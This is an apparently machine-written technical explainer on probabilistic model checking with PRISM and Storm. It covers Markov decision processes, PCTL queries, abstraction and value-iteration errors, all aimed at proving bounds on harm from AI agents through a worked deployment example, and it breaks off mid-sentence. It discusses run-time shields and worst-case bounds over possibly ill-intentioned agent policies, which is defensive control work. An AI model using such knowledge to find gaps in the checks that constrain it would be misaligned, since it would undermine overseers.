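# Probabilistic model checking and proved bounds on harm

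## Markov chains, decision processes and the probability of harm

Probabilistic model checking is a set of methods for calculating how likely a system is to reach some condition. The user supplies a mathematical model, which lists the system's possible states and the probabilities of moving between them, and a requirement written in a formal logic. A program called a model checker works through the entire model and returns either a yes or no (is the chance of an intrusion at most 0.0001%?) or a number (what is the chance?). Simulation, by contrast, samples some of the possible runs and estimates the answer from those. Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking*, trace the first algorithms to the 1980s and the first industrial-strength tools to the 2000s. Engineers have applied these methods to wireless protocols, security protocols, power management and many other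 problems.

People who work on AI safety want a proved bound on the probability of harm because testing cannot supply one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that red-teaming, where testers try to provoke bad behaviour, can find failures but gives no quantifiable guarantee when it finds none. If some states of a model represent harm, a model checker can compute an upper bound on the probability of ever entering them. This bound accounts for every run of the model, including those no tester thought of.

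Two of the best-known model checkers are PRISM and Storm, both open source. PRISM reached version 4.11 in October 2026, and its modelling language has become a common format that other tools, including Storm, can read. Storm began at RWTH Aachen University in 2012, with speed on large models as a main aim, and version 1.13.0 came out in May 2026. Users can also use Storm from Python, which *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates on a children's board game.

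### Chains, choices and policies

A Markov chain is a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. Formally, it consists of a set of states $S$, an initial state, a table $P$ in which $P(s,s')$ is the probability of going from $s$ to $s'$ in one step (each row sums to 1), and labels that mark states of interest, such as "harm". A path is a possible sequence of states. The probability that a run begins with a given finite path is the product of the step probabilities along it. The reachability probability of a set of states is the total probability of all paths that reach the set.

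A Markov decision process (MDP) adds decisions to a Markov chain. In each state, one or more actions are available, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. At each step, an action is chosen, and the next state is then drawn at random according to that action's probabilities.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent has to deploy a change to live software. In the state "running", the old version is in service and the change is waiting. If the agent deploys at once, the change works with probability 0.9 and the system is "done"; with probability 0.1 it becomes "faulty". The agent can also deploy in stages, starting with a few users. This leads to "done" with probability 0.5, to "faulty" with 0.02, and back to "running" with 0.48, because the trial was inconclusive. In "faulty", the agent can press on with a quick repair, which leads to "done" with probability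 0.8 and to "harm" (such as lost customer data) with 0.2. It can also roll back, which leads to "running" with probability 0.9 and to "harm" with 0.1. The system never leaves "done" or "harm".

In PRISM's language the whole model takes a few lines:

```
mdp
module deployment
  s : [0..3] init 0; // 0 running, 1 faulty, 2 done, 3 harm
  [at_once]   s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [stages]    s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.48:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=1);
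  [press_on]  s=1 -> 0.8:(s'=2) + 0.2:(s'=3);
  [roll_back] s=1 -> 0.9:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [stay]      s>1 -> (s'=s);
endmodule
label "done" = s=2;
label "harm" = s=3;
```

The probability of harm in an MDP depends on what the agent does, so it is undefined until a policy is fixed. A policy is a rule that picks the action in every situation, also called a "strategy", "scheduler" or "adversary" in the literature. *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, by Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, gives a general definition in which a policy may use the entire history so far and may choose at random. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a deterministic one never randomises. Once a policy is fixed, no choices remain open and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, called the induced chain, in which harm has a definite probability.

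The deployment example has two states with a real choice and two actions in each, hence four policies that are both memoryless and deterministic. Write $x$ for the probability of harm from "running" and $y$ for the same from "faulty". Each value is the average of the values of the successor states, with "harm" counting as 1 and "done" as 0. For an agent that deploys in stages and rolls back,

$$x = 0.48x + 0.02y, \qquad y = 0.9x + 0.1.$$

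Substituting the second equation into the first gives $0.502x = 0.002$, so $x = 1/251$. An agent that deploys at once and rolls back has $x = 0.1y$ and the same equation for $y$, so $0.91x = 0.01$ and $x = 1/91$. Adding up the paths gives the same result. Harm on the first attempt has probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, each further attempt multiplies that by 0.09, and the series sums to $0.01/0.91$. The two policies that press on are easier to solve because $y$ is 0.2.

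| In "running" | In "faulty" | Harm from "running" | Harm from "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| at once | press on | 1/50 = 0.02 | 0.2 |
| at once | roll back | 1/91 ≈ 0.0110 | 10/91 ≈ 0.110 |
| in stages | press on | 1/130 ≈ 0.0077 | 0.2 |
| in stages | roll back | 1/251 ≈ 0.0040 | 26/251 ≈ 0.104 |

The worst-case harm probability, Pmax, is the largest probability of harm under any policy, and here it is 0.02. The smallest, Pmin, is 1/251. Forejt and colleagues build on a standard theorem that, for reaching a set of states, some memoryless deterministic policy always attains the maximum probability and another attains the minimum. The four policies in the table are therefore enough to find both values, even though an agent could also randomise or remember its past failures. For instance, an agent that deploys at once, rolls back the first time something breaks and presses on the second time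 causes harm with probability 0.0118, which is between Pmin and Pmax. Listing policies quickly becomes impractical, since fifty states with two actions each already give about $10^{15}$ of them, so model checkers solve for Pmax directly, by methods that have errors of their own.

### Writing the question down

PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) is the usual language for requirements on such models. Its path formulas describe a single run. $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds in the next state, $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi_2$ means that $\varphi_2$ holds at some point and $\varphi_1$ holds until then, and $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ ("eventually $\varphi$") is the special case of $\mathsf{U}$ with no condition on the earlier states. Its state formulas combine labels with "and" and "not", and can also use the operator $\mathsf{P}$ to compare the probability of a path formula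 with a threshold. For example, the requirement that harm is reached with probability at most 0.02 is written `P<=0.02 [F "harm"]`.

That formula has only one possible reading on a Markov chain but could have several on an MDP, where it is defined to be true in a state if the probability meets the threshold under all policies. Checking an upper threshold therefore means computing Pmax and comparing it with the threshold, and checking a lower threshold means doing the same with Pmin. PRISM and Storm also return the values themselves. For the deployment example, `Pmax=? [F "harm"]` yields 0.02 and `Pmin=? [F "harm"]` yields about 0.004.

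Because a formula must hold under all policies, a formula and its apparent opposite can both be false. In the example, `P<=0.01 [F "harm"]` is false because one can deploy at once and press on, and `P>0.01 [F "harm"]` is false because one can deploy in stages and roll back. A failed check on an MDP means that some policy breaks the requirement, but others may still satisfy it.

Formulas can also be nested, which allows requirements about danger as well as about harm itself. A user might want to limit the probability that the agent ever reaches a state from which some policy would cause harm with probability above 0.15. In the example, "faulty" is such a state. The probability of ever reaching it is at most 0.1 when the agent deploys at once, whether or not it returns for a second attempt after a failure, because only the first visit counts.

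### One policy, every policy, some policy

A user who wants a bound on harm may mean any of three claims, and the same software can prove all three.

The narrowest claim concerns one fixed policy. The user applies the policy to the MDP and computes the probability of harm in the induced chain, which is 1/251 for the careful agent. This number is exact and often small, but it holds only for that policy. An agent that follows the policy except for pressing on when things break has nearly twice the risk, 1/130, and one that is impatient at both points has five times the risk. Volk and colleagues show how much such probabilities can differ between policies in a board game where players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The players pick all the cherries with probability 0.773 under the policy that is best for winning, and 0.912 under a policy aimed at cherries. If the event were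 harm instead of picking all the cherries, 0.773 would be correct for an agent that plays to win but a serious underestimate for one with other aims. The fixed-policy claim is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the deployed agent follows the policy in the model.

The claim about every policy drops that condition. It holds however clever or ill-intentioned the agent is, as we can show by giving each state of the example a score: 0.02 for "running", 0.2 for "faulty", 0 for "done" and 1 for "harm". From "running", deploying at once leads to an expected score of $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, the same as before, and deploying in stages lowers it to 0.0136. From "faulty", pressing on keeps the expected score at 0.2 and rolling back lowers it to 0.118. Since no action raises the expected score, no sequence of actions can raise it either, however the agent chooses them. The average score over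 all runs therefore cannot exceed the initial 0.02, and because a run that ends in harm scores 1, at most 2% of runs can end that way. The proof depends only on the available actions and the probabilities of their outcomes, not on the agent's goals, training or intelligence, which makes this a natural claim to want about a system whose inner workings nobody understands.

The third claim is that a safe policy exists. PCTL's probability operator always ranges over all policies, so this claim has to be written as a double negative. "Some policy keeps the probability of harm to at most 0.005" becomes "it is not the case that every policy exceeds 0.005", or `!P>0.005 [F "harm"]`. The claim is true here, since Pmin is about 0.004. It is useful to a designer because the model checker can also produce the policy that achieves the minimum, and the designer can then build a controller that follows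 it. It is of very little use for assessing an agent that already exists, because it establishes only that the agent could behave safely.

A policy that does nothing can also satisfy an existence claim. If we add an action "wait" that keeps the system in "running", Pmin drops to zero because the agent can avoid harm by never deploying. PRISM's multi-objective queries address this by requiring the same policy to be both safe and useful. For example, `multi(P<0.01 [F "harm"], P>=0.99 [F "done"])` is true if a single policy meets both conditions. Deploying in stages with rollback does, finishing with probability 250/251. When reading published results, it matters whether an expression appears inside `multi(...)`. According to the PRISM manual, `P<0.01 [F "error"]` on its own covers all strategies, while the same expression inside `multi(...)` concerns, by default, the existence of one.

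What a bound on harm proves also depends on whose choices the actions in an MDP represent. Forejt and colleagues note that, besides an agent's decisions, these choices can represent the unknown behaviour of an environment, the order in which parallel components act, or parts of the system too complicated to model. A bound that covers every policy still holds, since it includes the worst combination of all these choices. But a claim that some policy keeps harm low becomes unreliable, because that policy may depend on the environment behaving favourably. Separating the agent's choices from the environment's requires a two-player game, which Kwiatkowska and Parker describe as a generalisation of MDPs.

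### When the worst case is too bad

Only the every-policy claim requires no trust in the agent, but it is often useless. Suppose the agent in the example also has permission to overwrite the live database, an action that leads from "running" to "harm" with probability 1. Pmax rises from 0.02 to 1. The four old policies are as safe as before and Pmin is unchanged, but the best bound that holds for every policy is now "harm has probability at most 1". A software agent with access to a command line will nearly always have some action of this kind. Pmax takes that action into account even though a sensible agent would never take it, because the every-policy claim assumes nothing about the agent's good sense.

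One way to lower the worst-case probability of harm is to remove some of the agent's actions. If the deployment system blocks pressing on, only the two policies with rollback remain and the worst case falls to 1/91. If the system instead forces staged deployment, the worst case is 1/130, and with both restrictions it is 1/251. Each of these bounds again holds for every policy, but in a smaller MDP. The user no longer has to assume anything about the agent, but does have to trust that the mechanism blocking the actions works. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic version called a shield, a run-time filter that blocks an action when its computed risk is too high.

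Removing actions outright can restrict an agent more than necessary. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with a row of states, where at each of four steps the agent chooses between a harmless action A and an action B that fails with probability 0.1. The requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.1 over the four steps. An agent that always chooses B fails with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, so it is false that every policy meets the requirement. But any policy that takes B at most once does meet it, so a filter must either count the uses of B or forbid more than it needs to. There are therefore useful claims between those about one policy and those about every policy, which cover all policies in some class. Much practical work consists of finding a class wide enough to contain the real agent and narrow enough to give a useful bound.

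### Harm within a time limit

The probabilities so far are for harm at any time. PCTL also has step-bounded operators, such as `F<=k "harm"`, which means that the run reaches harm within $k$ steps. In the deployment example, the worst-case probability is 0 for one step and 0.02 for two or more, because under the most dangerous policy any harm occurs within two steps. Under the careful policy, the probability is 0.002 after two steps, 0.00296 after three and about 0.00346 after four, and it approaches 1/251 as the limit grows. With a step limit, the policy that maximizes or minimizes the probability of harm may have to depend on the number of steps left as well as the current state.

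A short time limit can hide nearly all of the risk. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which proposes bounds on the risk of harm as thresholds for accepting or rejecting an action, includes an example where an action's harm probability is the probability that the next state is harmful. By that measure, both ways of deploying have zero risk, because "harm" is two steps from "running". A filter that checked only one step ahead would not reject either action until the system was already faulty, when even the better action carries a risk of 0.1. For existence claims, a limit of any length has a similar gap, because if the agent can wait, a policy that idles for $k$ steps and then deploys recklessly causes no harm within those $k$ steps.

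An unbounded query has a different problem. It works in the example because every run ends, but real agents seldom stop after one job. If "done" instead leads back to "running" with the next change waiting, every policy eventually reaches harm with probability 1. Pmin and Pmax are then both 1, so the query gives the same result for the careful agent and the reckless one. Könighofer and colleagues note that an event with a very low probability at any time will happen given enough time, and this is why work on probabilistic shields often uses a finite horizon. They suggest basing the horizon on the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs.

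The agents differ again when the horizon is finite. Over 100 changes, the careful policy causes harm with probability of about 33% and the reckless one with about 87%, compared with 0.4% and 2% for a single change. A bound on harm therefore means little unless the reader knows how much activity it covers. To keep the risk over 100 changes below 1%, the risk per change would have to be about 0.01%, roughly one-fortieth of the risk under the best policy in the example.

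## Building a finite model of a system

The deployment model has four states, few enough to list by hand. Realistic models can have millions, so the modeller writes a short program from which the model checker generates the states.

### From commands to states

Each line in the body of the PRISM code for the deployment example is a guarded command. It has an action name in square brackets, a condition called the guard, and a list of possible updates with their probabilities. The command `[at_once] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=1)` applies whenever `s` is 0, and `s'` stands for the new value of `s`. To build the model, the checker starts from the initial state and applies every command whose guard is true. It repeats this for each state it reaches until it finds no new states.

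When several guards are true at once in an MDP, the policy chooses among their commands. In a file that begins with `dtmc` (for "discrete-time Markov chain") instead of `mdp`, PRISM picks one of these commands uniformly at random. If the deployment file began that way, PRISM would report a probability of harm of 9/733, or about 0.012, instead of the worst case of 0.02.

Larger models consist of several modules, usually one for each component of the system. A module can read the variables of the others but change only its own. Modules that share an action name have to take that action together, so each can block the others. Suppose that a quick repair needs the approval of an engineer who is sometimes away:

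```
module engineer
  e : [0..1] init 0; // 0 away, 1 on call
  [press_on] e=1 -> true;
  [shift]    true -> (e'=1-e);
endmodule
```

With this module added, the agent can continue only when `s` and `e` are both 1. The model now has eight states because each of the original four can occur with the engineer either away or on call.

A system of $n$ components with $k$ states each can have up to $k^n$ states, a problem known as state explosion. Ten independent copies of the deployment model have about a million states, and twenty have about $10^{12}$. A factory model in *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Parker, 2011) grows from 58,400 states with three jobs to 41.6 million with seven. *Symblicit Exploration and Elimination for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2020) points out that state explosion affects probabilistic checking in two ways, because the program has to store all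 the states and transition probabilities and also keep a number for every state and update it repeatedly.

### A children's game with 22,469 states

The board game Orchard, used in the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, is a convenient example because its size is known exactly. On each turn, a player rolls a six-sided die. Four faces each let the player pick a fruit of one particular kind, one lets the player pick any fruit, and one moves a raven a step closer. The players win if they pick all sixteen fruits, four of each kind, before the raven takes five steps.

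Volk and colleagues left out of their model the number of players, which makes no difference in a cooperative game, and the contents of the basket, which follow from what is left on the trees. No program checks such decisions about what to leave out. Their PRISM version has modules for the player, the trees and the raven, and the variables in these modules allow 52,500 combinations of values. Only 22,469 of these can occur: 3,120 positions before a throw, six times as many after one, and 629 finished games.

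The model has 44,954 transitions, five more than the rules imply. The extra ones appear to come from inconsistent capitalisation. One module has an action called `nochoice` and another has `noChoice`, so the two do not synchronise, and five of the winning states get a second loop back to themselves. This does not change any probability. But if the engineer module above had `press_On` instead of `press_on`, the agent could press on with nobody on call.

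### Smaller models with the same answer

Decision diagrams save memory by storing repeated parts of a model only once. The program writes each state as a string of bits. The diagram is a graph in which each node tests one bit and has one edge for each value, and following the edges from the top leads to the stored value. The program merges identical parts of the graph and drops any test that doesn't affect the result. To store transitions, it uses the bits of both the old and new states, and the stored value is the probability. Volk and colleagues obtained a diagram with 88 nodes for the states of Orchard and one with 946 nodes for its transitions. Parker's factory model with seven jobs takes 186 kilobytes as a diagram and 5.4 gigabytes as a list of non-zero entries.

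Representing the model as a diagram does not change a bound on harm, because the model is still the same. According to PRISM's *Computation engines*, the tool's four core engines, some of which use diagrams, should give the same results under the same algorithms and settings.

The savings are hard to predict, however, because they depend on the order in which the diagram tests the bits. Parker's example is the formula "$x_1$ and $y_1$, or $x_2$ and $y_2$, or ...". With $n$ pairs, the diagram needs $2n+2$ nodes if each $x$ is next to its $y$, but $2^{n+1}$ if all the $x$'s come first. For twenty pairs, the first order needs 42 nodes and the second about two million. Diagrams also work badly when a model contains many different numbers, since each number needs its own end point. Hahn and Hartmanns show this with a seven-state model of Zeroconf, a protocol by which devices choose their own network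 addresses. After five rounds of calculation, every state has a different value, and a diagram of those values saves nothing. By default, PRISM therefore uses a diagram for the model and an ordinary array for the values. A model whose probabilities all came from separate measurements would probably compress poorly too.

Bisimulation reduces the number of states by merging those that behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every action in either state has a counterpart in the other that leads to each group of bisimilar states with the same probability. Because this definition refers to itself, the usual algorithm starts with one group per label and splits groups until the states in each group are bisimilar. Merging these states does not change Pmin or Pmax, so any bound on harm proved for the smaller model also holds for the original.

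In Orchard, merging bisimilar states removes 95% of the states. Much of this reduction comes from all four trees following the same rules, so having four apples and one pear left is equivalent to having one apple and four pears. The 625 possible combinations of remaining fruit therefore reduce to 70. For a question about cherries, the labels would distinguish the cherry tree from the others, and fewer states could merge. Real systems may also have less symmetry than a game. For example, two servers that fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.1001 are not bisimilar, even if the difference has little practical effect.

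Hahn and Hartmanns use another exact method, which removes states one at a time and redirects their probability. The careful agent, which deploys in stages and rolls back, goes from "running" to "faulty" with probability 0.02. If we remove "faulty", this 0.02 is split into 0.018 that returns to "running" and 0.002 that goes to "harm". The state "running" now leads to itself with probability 0.498, to "done" with 0.5 and to "harm" with 0.002. The loop only delays the outcome, so we divide 0.002 by the probability of leaving "running", 0.502. The probability of harm is therefore $0.002/0.502 = 1/251$, as before.

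A program can also leave most of a model unbuilt and still prove a valid bound, if it counts every unexplored state as harmful. For example, if no policy causes harm within the explored part with probability above 0.02, and no policy leaves that part with probability above 0.001, then the probability of harm in the whole model is at most 0.021 under any policy. Hahn and Hartmanns report that such methods can finish in seconds where exhaustive ones run out of time or memory, but only if most of the probability is concentrated in a small part of the model, which is uncommon in published case studies. Bounds that cover every policy are especially difficult to get this way, because some policy may lead directly to the unexplored part.

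### Grouping states that differ

When exact methods are not enough, the remaining option is to merge states that behave differently. The result is an abstraction, a smaller model in which one state stands for many. It is sound if a harm bound proved for it also holds for the original. A simple way to build a sound abstraction is as follows:

1. Divide the states into groups, and label a group "harm" if any of its members is a harm state.
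2. Give each group all the actions of all its members.
3. For each action, add up the probabilities of landing in each group.
4. Compute Pmax for the smaller model.

For every policy in the original model, some policy in the smaller model passes through the same groups of states with the same probabilities. Pmax is therefore at least as high in the smaller model as in the original, so any upper bound on Pmax in the smaller model also holds for the original.

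The bound can be much higher, though, because the smaller model also allows behaviour that the original does not. Suppose we group "running" and "faulty" in the deployment example into a single state, "open". All four actions are available in "open", including rolling back when nothing has gone wrong. Each rollback leads to "harm" with probability 0.1 and otherwise back to "open", so a policy that keeps rolling back eventually causes harm with probability 1. The bound rises from 0.02 to 1, which is still true but useless because no probability can exceed 1.

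Grouping states can also replace a random outcome with a nondeterministic choice. Suppose that "faulty" covers two equally likely kinds of fault, and that pressing on causes harm with probability 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. An agent that deploys at once and always presses on then causes harm with probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. In the abstraction, the kind of fault becomes a choice, and the bound rises to 0.03 because it assumes the worse kind. Using the average, 0.2, would keep the bound at 0.02, but that abstraction is not sound, because the true probability may be higher if the agent can influence which kind of fault occurs.

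Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker describe in *Probabilistic Model Checking* how tools refine an abstraction that is too coarse. If the bound computed from the abstraction is low enough, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the tool examines the paths responsible for the high bound. If those paths exist in the original model, the requirement fails. If they don't, the tool uses them to decide which groups of states to split, then tries again.

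The simpler versions of this method give only an upper bound on Pmax, so a high value could mean either that the system is dangerous or that the abstraction is poor. A later version treats the abstraction as a game in which one player makes the system's original choices and the other makes the choices introduced by the grouping. Solving the game gives both an upper and a lower bound. For the state "open", the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is 0, which shows that the group needs splitting. Kwiatkowska and colleagues applied this method to the Zeroconf protocol to find the maximum probability that a new device still has no address after a given time. The abstraction has 881 states regardless of the number of available addresses, while the full model has 432,185 states for 32 addresses and 838,905 for 64.

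### Cutting a continuous system into cells

Positions, temperatures and waiting times can take infinitely many values, so a model checker cannot list them. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the usual construction. The modeller divides the range of values into finitely many cells, picks a representative point in each and computes the probability of moving from that point to every other cell. The cells become the states of a finite MDP.

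Suppose the load on a machine changes at each step by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, with all amounts equally likely, and that a load above 1 is harmful. From a load of $x$ between 0.8 and 1, the probability of harm in the next step is $(x-0.8)/0.4$. For the cell from 0.8 to 0.9, this probability is 0.125 at the midpoint but close to 0.25 at the upper end, so a bound based on the midpoint alone could be false.

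One remedy is to prove how large the error can be and add it to the result. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) includes a theorem of this kind for requirements with a time limit. The error depends on the number of steps, the size of the cells, how sharply the transition probabilities change between points, and the size of the region the requirement concerns. If the finite model gives a worst case of 0.01 and the error is at most 0.002, the proved bound is 0.012. Smaller cells reduce the error but bring back state explosion. With six continuous variables, halving the cell width along every axis produces 64 times as many cells.

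The other remedy is to put the error into the model as a range. In the example, the transition from the cell to "harm" gets a probability range of 0 to 0.25, which includes the correct value for every load in the cell. The result is an interval MDP, whose transition probabilities are known only to lie in given ranges. The checker obtains a valid bound by assuming the worst values in those ranges. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) argues that this gives more accurate results than an ordinary MDP with a separate error term. Ranges can still give a loose bound, because the worst values for different transitions may belong to different points in the cell and never occur together. The same paper adds a second layer of intervals to obtain tighter bounds.

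A finite model can represent the error from approximating random waiting times as an extra choice for the policy. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) divides each timer's range into intervals and keeps each interval's probability, but lets the policy choose the exact time within the interval. Suppose a repair and a failure each take between 0 and 10 minutes, with all times equally likely, and harm occurs if the failure comes first. The true probability of harm is 0.5. With two intervals per timer, both times fall in the same interval half the time, and the policy can then make the failure come first, so the upper bound is 0.75. With ten intervals, it is 0.55.

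### Choices without probabilities

The same device is useful when nobody knows the probabilities. The choices in an MDP can also represent those of someone other than the agent, such as a person attacking a security system, an example that Kwiatkowska and colleagues give. Some safety proposals treat people in general the same way.

The engineer's shifts in the example above are a case of this. The `[shift]` command has no probability attached, so the policy decides when the engineer is on call. Requiring approval then leaves the worst case at 0.02, because a policy can deploy at once, wait for the engineer to arrive and then continue. If a modeller instead assumes that the engineer is on call at random for half of all faults, and that faults must be handled immediately, the worst case falls to about 0.016. That figure may be wrong if most faults occur during working hours, when the engineer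 is there, but the 0.02 bound still holds.

Bounds obtained this way can be too high because the policy in an ordinary MDP can depend on the entire state, including things that no real agent or attacker could know. Volk and colleagues tested a version of Orchard in which someone secretly steals fruit before the game begins. Players who can see the trees win with probability 0.666, and those who have to infer what fruit is left win with probability 0.660. If winning stood for harm, 0.666 would be a valid bound for both. The difference is small in this game, but it can be much larger where the hidden information matters more, as when an attacker has to guess a password. Models that limit the information a policy can use avoid the problem, but no algorithm can compute their worst case exactly in general.

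## Computing the bound and the errors it can contain

The worst case of 0.02 in the deployment example came from solving four small sets of equations, one for each policy. A model checker instead solves a single set of equations whose answer is Pmax. Most tools approximate this answer, and their usual method can stop well below the true probability of harm.

### One equation for the worst case

Write $v(s)$ for the worst-case probability of harm from state $s$. It is 1 in the harm states. In every other state it satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

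$$v(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, v(s').$$

Each action is worth the average of the values of the states it can lead to, and the state takes the value of its most dangerous action. For Pmin, the maximum becomes a minimum. In the deployment example, with $x$ for "running", $y$ for "faulty" and 0 for "done", the equations are

$$x = \max(0.1y,\; 0.48x + 0.02y), \qquad y = \max(0.2,\; 0.9x + 0.1),$$

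and the solution is $x = 0.02$, $y = 0.2$.

We had to set the value of "done" to 0 ourselves. It leads only to itself, so its Bellman equation is $v = v$, which any number satisfies. If we give every state the value 1, including "done", all the equations hold, because an average of ones is one.

Pmax is the smallest nonnegative solution. It is a solution because the worst an agent can do is take the most dangerous action now and continue in the most dangerous way. No nonnegative solution is smaller, because the values of any such solution can serve as the scores in the earlier proof about every policy. No action raises the expected score and harm scores 1, so the probability of harm can't exceed the score of the initial state.

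That proof needs only that no action raises the expected score, so it also covers assignments that don't solve the equation exactly. A Bellman update replaces every value with the right-hand side of its equation. If no value goes up, the old values were all upper bounds on Pmax. Several algorithms below depend on this fact. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, state it in terms of lattice theory, where Pmax is the least fixed point of the update.

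### Value iteration

Value iteration starts with 0 for every state except the harm states and repeatedly applies Bellman updates. In the deployment example, the first update raises the value of "faulty" to 0.2, because pressing on can cause harm immediately, but leaves "running" at 0. The second update raises "running" to 0.02, because "running" can lead to "faulty", and the third changes nothing.

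After $k$ updates, each value is exactly the worst-case probability of harm within $k$ steps. The time-limited query `F<=100 "harm"` therefore needs 100 updates, and rounding is the only approximation.

A query without a time limit is harder, because the values may keep rising forever, as they do towards 1/251 under the careful policy. The program has to stop somewhere, and the usual rule is to stop when the largest change in any state's value falls below a threshold. (It has to look at all the states. In the example, "running" does not change at all in the first round.)

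### Stopping too soon

A small change in the last round does not mean that little change remains. Consider a state that leads to harm with probability $10^{-7}$ and to safety with probability $10^{-7}$, and otherwise stays where it is. The run leaves the state eventually, and both exits are equally likely, so the true probability of harm is 0.5. After $k$ updates, value iteration has reached

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - (1 - 2\times 10^{-7})^k\right).$$

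The first update moves the value from 0 to $10^{-7}$. If the program stops when the absolute change is below $10^{-6}$, it stops here and returns $10^{-7}$, which is five million times too low. If it uses the relative change instead, dividing each change by the new value, it continues for about 912,000 updates and returns 0.083, a sixth of the true probability.

Both errors are dangerous because they understate harm. Plain value iteration approaches Pmax from below, so when it stops early it returns a proved lower bound on Pmax, but the user wanted an upper bound. In this example, a check of `P<=0.1 [F "harm"]` would succeed even though harm has probability 0.5. The same error would be conservative if the states stood for a completed mission, since the system would then be better than reported.

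A program could avoid this failure by removing the self-loop, as in the state elimination described earlier. In larger models the delay can come from long cycles, which are harder to remove. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) gives a five-state MDP whose correct maximum is 0.75. Both PRISM and Storm returned 0.7248 with an absolute threshold of $10^{-6}$, an error more than 25,000 times as large as the threshold. Tightening the threshold to $10^{-8}$ gave 0.7497.

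The problem also occurs in models that were not built to expose it. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, warn that implementations of value iteration can be wrong by several orders of magnitude, and Quatmann and Katoen credit them with finding the problem in practical benchmarks. On most case studies, though, value iteration converges quickly enough for the error to stay within the threshold. Hartmanns and Kaminski give this as the reason tools went on reporting its results as definitive.

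Storm's tutorial uses the Orchard game as an example, in which the best probability of winning is 0.6314. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision setting from its default of $10^{-6}$ to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815. The error of about 0.05 is smaller than 0.1, but the stopping rule did not guarantee that it would be.

Plain value iteration is still the default in PRISM. The PRISM manual for version 4.10.1 gives a relative threshold of $10^{-6}$ and a limit of 10,000 iterations, after which the program reports an error. In the example with two rare exits, PRISM would reach that limit and report an error instead of the wrong answer of 0.083. The limit does not prevent wrong answers in models where the changes fall below the threshold sooner. Storm also used value iteration by default in 2018, according to Quatmann and Katoen. The 2026 tutorial confirms the default precision of $10^{-6}$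 and shows how to select other methods.

### Adding a sequence from above

Interval iteration, which the computer scientists Haddad and Monmege proposed in 2014, runs value iteration twice. One sequence starts from 0 as before. The other starts from 1 in every state that can still reach harm, and it moves down. The true value always lies between them. In the deployment example, the two sequences are:

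| Updates | "Running" from below | "Running" from above | "Faulty" from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.136 | 0.334 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.072 | 0.222 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.023 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Every number in the last two columns is a valid bound on harm, so a user who only needs to know that the worst case is at most 0.05 can stop after five updates.

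To compute the value itself to within $\varepsilon$, the program continues until the two sequences differ by less than $2\varepsilon$ and returns the midpoint. The midpoint may be too low, though by less than $\varepsilon$, so anyone who needs a strict bound on harm should use the upper value.

On slow models, the interval still takes many updates to narrow, so the user has to wait but doesn't get a wrong answer. For the state with two rare exits, the first update narrows the interval only from $[0, 1]$ to $[10^{-7}, 1 - 10^{-7}]$, and getting within $10^{-6}$ of the answer takes about 66 million updates. On Quatmann and Katoen's five-state example, both tools needed roughly 300,000 iterations.

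### Why waiting breaks the upper sequence

Suppose the agent can also wait, an action that keeps the system in "running". Waiting is harmless and leaves Pmax at 0.02. But the equation for "running" becomes

$$x = \max(x,\; 0.1y,\; 0.48x + 0.02y),$$

and the upper sequence now starts at 1 and stays at 1 forever. The value 1 justifies itself: "running" can be worth 1 because waiting leads to "running", which is worth 1. In fact every $x$ from 0.02 to 1 now solves the equations, with a suitable $y$. The sequence from below still finds 0.02, the smallest solution, but the one from above stops at the largest.

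The cause is an end component, a set of states and actions that a policy can stay within forever, and in which it can get from any state to any other. Here it consists of "running" and the wait action. If the agent could also pause and resume the deployment, the end component would be larger, because the values of "paused" and "running" could then each be derived from the other. Real models have many such loops, since software can usually retry, poll or do nothing.

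The remedy is to collapse each end component into a single state that keeps only the actions leading out of it. This does not change Pmax, because the agent can reach any exit from anywhere inside the component with probability 1, so all its states have the same Pmax, and staying inside forever causes no harm. In the example, collapsing deletes the wait action, and the upper sequence again falls to 0.02. A component with no exits, like "done", gets the value 0.

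Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that collapsing changes the model's structure and needs extra memory, which matters when the model barely fits in memory. Collapsing is unnecessary for Pmin. The program searches the model's graph, ignoring the actual probabilities, to find the states from which some policy avoids harm altogether, and fixes their values at 0.

### Getting an upper bound sooner

Sound value iteration, Quatmann and Katoen's method, avoids starting from the crude guess of 1. For a Markov chain, it keeps two numbers for each state $s$: the probability $h_k(s)$ of reaching harm within $k$ steps, and the probability $u_k(s)$ that the outcome is still undecided after $k$ steps. If $m$ is the highest probability of harm in any undecided state, then in the state where it occurs

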